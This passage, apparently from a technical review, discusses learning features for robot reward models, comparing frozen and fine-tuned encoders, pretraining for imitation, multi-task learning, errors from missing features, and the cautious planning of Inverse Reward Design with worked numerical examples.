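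Tian and colleagues used the same 150 ranked triplets to tune an encoder and to train an ordinary reward model, so both methods required the same amount of human ranking. They describe ordinary reward learning as a competitive baseline in their simplest environment. Tuning the encoder had a large advantage only in the more realistic robot simulation, and that method also used expert videos, which may account for part of the advantage.

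If a large pretrained model already supplied the features, people might need to do almost no work to teach them. Tian and colleagues tested several image encoders with the same matching reward as their own method. On the task of pushing two objects together, the rank correlation with the true reward was 0.59 for their encoder, 0.03 for one trained on first-person videos and −0.09 for one trained on labelled photographs. Another encoder scored −0.10, which rose to 0.19 after further training on images of the task without human feedback. These encoders are several years old, so newer ones may do better.

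Designers can *freeze* a pretrained encoder, so that training changes only the parts built on top of it, or *fine-tune* it along with those parts. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares the two approaches in otherwise identical robot policies built on the image encoder DINOv2. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the fine-tuned policy succeeded 97.0% of the time and the frozen one 77.2%. A policy whose encoder started from random weights and trained only on the tasks reached 78.1%, so pretraining helped only when the encoder was fine-tuned. In *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), freezing the vision encoder of a larger robot model lowered its success rate by 40%.

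Both studies trained policies, which may need finer detail than a reward. A policy needs a cup's exact position to pick it up, while a reward may depend only on whether the cup is upright. Still, the results show that features learned first don't have to stay fixed, since the best policies started from pretrained features and then changed them during the task.

Some recent reward models for robots nevertheless use frozen encoders. *Dream2Reward* (2026) freezes its image and language encoders and trains only the network that uses their output. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lets people name the qualities on which they compare behaviour. Its reward model freezes the vision encoder of a pretrained vision-language model and fine-tunes the rest. Efficient training was a reason for this design, so it is only weak evidence that frozen features are good enough.

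An ablation in *SIRL* compares learning a reward on a frozen encoder with letting reward training change the encoder. Freezing produced better rewards when the encoder had been trained with similarity answers. With every other encoder, including those trained on preferences or by reconstruction, rewards were better when training could change it. Freezing probably protects good features from misleading comparisons, but it also preserves bad ones.

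Pretraining can also supply relevant features along with many irrelevant ones. The general-purpose reward model Robometer, for instance, could barely distinguish opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one. A pretrained model may therefore greatly reduce the need to teach features from scratch, but we may still need to find out which of its features this person cares about.

### A test of pretraining in imitation

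If learning features first were useful in general, it should also help systems that copy demonstrations. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, tested this on ten tasks, including simulated movement, video games and moving coloured shapes around a flat surface. They used five ways to learn features from images: reconstructing the image, predicting the next one, inferring the action between two images, and two kinds of contrastive learning. They tried training the encoder first and then the whole policy, as well as training both at once by adding the feature loss to the imitation loss.

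The main baseline had no separate loss for features. It learned to imitate the demonstrations from images that the researchers had altered, for instance by shifting or rotating them. These alterations raised the score on a reaching task from 452 to 874, and on new levels of a fruit-collecting game from 2.2 to 13.7. The best pretraining methods scored only slightly higher, at 907 and 15.6. No method consistently beat the baseline by much across the tasks.

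The results also allow a comparison of the two orders. The table shows some cases where the order made a large difference.

| Task | Method for learning features | Altered images only | Features first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | reconstruction | 690 | 458 | 724 |
| Reaching a target | predicting the next image | 874 | 774 | 898 |
| Fruit game, new levels | inferring the action | 13.7 | 15.6 | 3.3 |
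| Moving a shape to a corner | contrastive learning over time | about 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

Neither pretraining the features nor training them together with the reward was better overall. On the movement tasks, training them together beat the baseline with all five methods, though often only slightly. On the games and the shape tasks, it sometimes badly hurt performance where pretraining had not.

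Chen and colleagues suspect that the encoders learned whatever was visually prominent, but the right action often depends on small details. In a platform game, a contrastive encoder responded mainly to the shape of the background, not to the obstacles and gold. A reward may depend on coarser information, such as whether the agent is close to the goal. When the researchers plotted encodings from seven expert runs of the game, states with similar expected returns appeared close together, but states that called for the same action did not. They suggest that pretraining might therefore help reward learning more than it helps imitation.

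Chen and colleagues' closest experiment to reward learning gives little support for this idea. It used *generative adversarial imitation learning*, in which a discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy learns to make its behaviour harder to tell apart. Pretraining both networks made little difference overall. The discriminator acts somewhat like a reward model, but the paper points out that it doesn't generally become a valid reward for the task. If the policy copied the expert perfectly, for example, the discriminator could no longer distinguish the two.

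None of the five methods used human input about features, so the study isn't evidence against similarity questions or feature traces. The successful baseline also relied on human judgement about how to alter the images. That judgement was wrong in a task where a robotic finger spins an object. The correct action depends on the finger's angle, and altering the images lowered the score from 940 to 730. The study does weaken the claim that a feature stage without human input is useful, at least for imitation. It tested the methods with limited demonstrations, when such a stage should help most.

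### Sharing features among many people

The third premise matters because learning features first can take many answers. If it takes 1,000 answers, and each new reward then takes 50 comparisons instead of 190, an owner with one task would need 1,050 answers instead of 190. Each reward saves 140 comparisons, so learning the features first reduces the total only when there are at least eight rewards to learn.

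But reward feedback can also produce shared features. In *multi-task* reward learning, one network learns from several people's comparisons. Everyone shares the early layers, and each person has a separate output. *Meta-learning* looks for starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new person. For example, if one owner's weight on tilt is −2 and another's is −6, starting from −4 leaves a change of 2 for each, while starting from 0 leaves a change of 2 for the first and 6 for the second. *SIRL* reports that earlier work found multi-task pretraining more stable and scalable than meta-learning, but that multi-task pretraining still requires a large, carefully chosen set of training environments.

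Multi-task learning has a condition much like the one for comparisons. If every reward is a weighted sum of four features, one person's choices reveal only one combination of them. Revealing all four takes at least four people with sufficiently different weights, each answering enough questions. This fits the grid-world simulations in *SIRL*, where asking ten people worked better than asking one person or asking 50 people only 20 questions each.

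The advantage of similarity questions in these simulations supports learning features in a separate stage when feedback is scarce. Multi-task learning might catch up if each person gave far more answers, so the simulations don't show whether a separate stage is still useful when feedback is plentiful. The paper didn't compare similarity questions with a meta-learned reward.

### A relevant feature dropped too early

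Later feedback can correct a reward that depends on colour if some comparisons separate colour from size. But if a frozen encoder has dropped the laptop, no later comparison can remove the resulting error, as the D/2 bound shows. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on how often the feature stage drops something relevant and how much feedback follows.

A standard approximation for linear regression illustrates the trade-off. With *n* labels, *k* features and random noise of variance σ², the average squared error, beyond the noise itself, is about

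σ²k/n + b²,

where b² is the error due to missing features. The first term shrinks as labels accumulate, but the second doesn't. Suppose σ² is 1, a feature stage has reduced 100 inputs to 6 features, and b² is 0.1 if one relevant feature is missing.

| Labels | 6 features, none missing | 6 features, one relevant feature missing | All 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 940 | 0.006 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
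| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.02 |

With 200 labels, even the flawed set of features does much better than the raw inputs, but with 5,000 it does about five times worse than they do. A complete set of features does better than the raw inputs at every number of labels, though the difference becomes small. The example assumes that the inputs vary separately in the labeled data and that the robot later works in similar situations. It also measures average error, so it would understate the harm from a flaw that rarely matters but is critical when it does.

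The designer can let later feedback change the encoder so that it recovers missing information, as long as the original observation still contains that information. Small changes may be safer. In *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), slight updates to a pretrained image encoder improved a robot's success at precise positioning when demonstrations were limited, while larger updates reduced it. This experiment also trained a policy rather than a reward.

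*Residual Reward Models* (2025) found another obstacle to repair. When a reward model trained on demonstrations with a squared-error loss switched to preferences with a cross-entropy loss, the training gradient shrank almost to zero and the model practically stopped learning. A residual model did much better by keeping the earlier reward and learning a correction to add to it.

A designer could treat features similarly and use the reward w · φ(o) + u(o), where φ is the frozen encoder and u is a second network that reads the raw observation. With a penalty on u, the reward would rely mainly on the chosen features until feedback gave strong evidence that one was missing. But u could also learn that red boxes are good, so the strength of the penalty would determine how much evidence is needed to add either a forgotten feature or a spurious one.

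### Staying uncertain and acting cautiously

A robot could also act so that the outcome is acceptable under every plausible reward, without choosing one set of features. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this approach for rewards that a designer writes by hand. In its example, a robot has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour in the places she had in mind, so the robot shouldn't conclude that she is indifferent to lava.

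The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. For possible true weights w, it calculates

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward, and φ̃ lists the average feature totals that the written reward produces in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so that w doesn't gain probability just by giving high scores to all behaviour. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require planning the robot's behaviour for every possible written reward, so the researchers approximate it. One approximation treats the behaviour in the training environment as β expert demonstrations and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

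In the toy-box example, suppose the designer has seen only large red boxes and small blue ones, and writes a reward for redness. If the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) were equally likely beforehand, the formula keeps the probability of each at one third, because all three give those boxes the same scores. The robot then enters a new room with a small red box and a large blue box nearby. There is also a large red box further away, and fetching it loses 1.2 points.

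| Choice | Only size matters | Both matter | Only colour matters | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small red box, nearby | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Large blue box, nearby | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Large red box, far away | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally picks the small red box. One that maximises the average reward picks either of the nearby boxes, while one that maximises the worst-case reward fetches the large red box from further away. If only size matters, this last robot scores 1.2 points less than it would have with the large blue box. If the large red box weren't there, the worst cases would tie and the robot would have reason to ask.

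Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar case with two sensors that always agree in training. In the new environment, one sensor reads some places as grass and the other reads them as the target. The literal robot goes to those places, while the cautious one goes to a target on which both sensors agree. In two of their four test conditions, the robot had a ready-made indicator for every type of terrain, including lava. In the harder two, it had only raw measurements and no indicator for lava. They report that their approach did substantially better than following the written reward literally.

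*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions several ways to act cautiously: maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole trajectory, and comparing each state's reward with that of some reference features. A reference point helps because adding a constant to a reward doesn't affect the choice between paths of equal length but can change which reward looks worst.

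These results are further evidence that a separate feature stage is unnecessary, since a robot can avoid some harmful mistakes without first working out which features matter. But inverse reward design needs a suitable set of possible rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the robot has a prior over true rewards and can approximately update it. If that prior excludes every reward that depends on the laptop, the robot has no reason to be careful near it.

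A very broad set of features creates the opposite problem, because almost every situation is new in some respect. If each feature independently has a 1% chance of taking a value that never came up in training, about 6% of situations contain something new with 6 features, and about 63% do with 100. A robot that treats every novelty as possible lava would then hesitate or take detours most of the time. Removing irrelevant features would let it be cautious in fewer cases. But if the feature stage also removes whatever distinguishes lava from dirt, the robot will cross the lava without hesitation.
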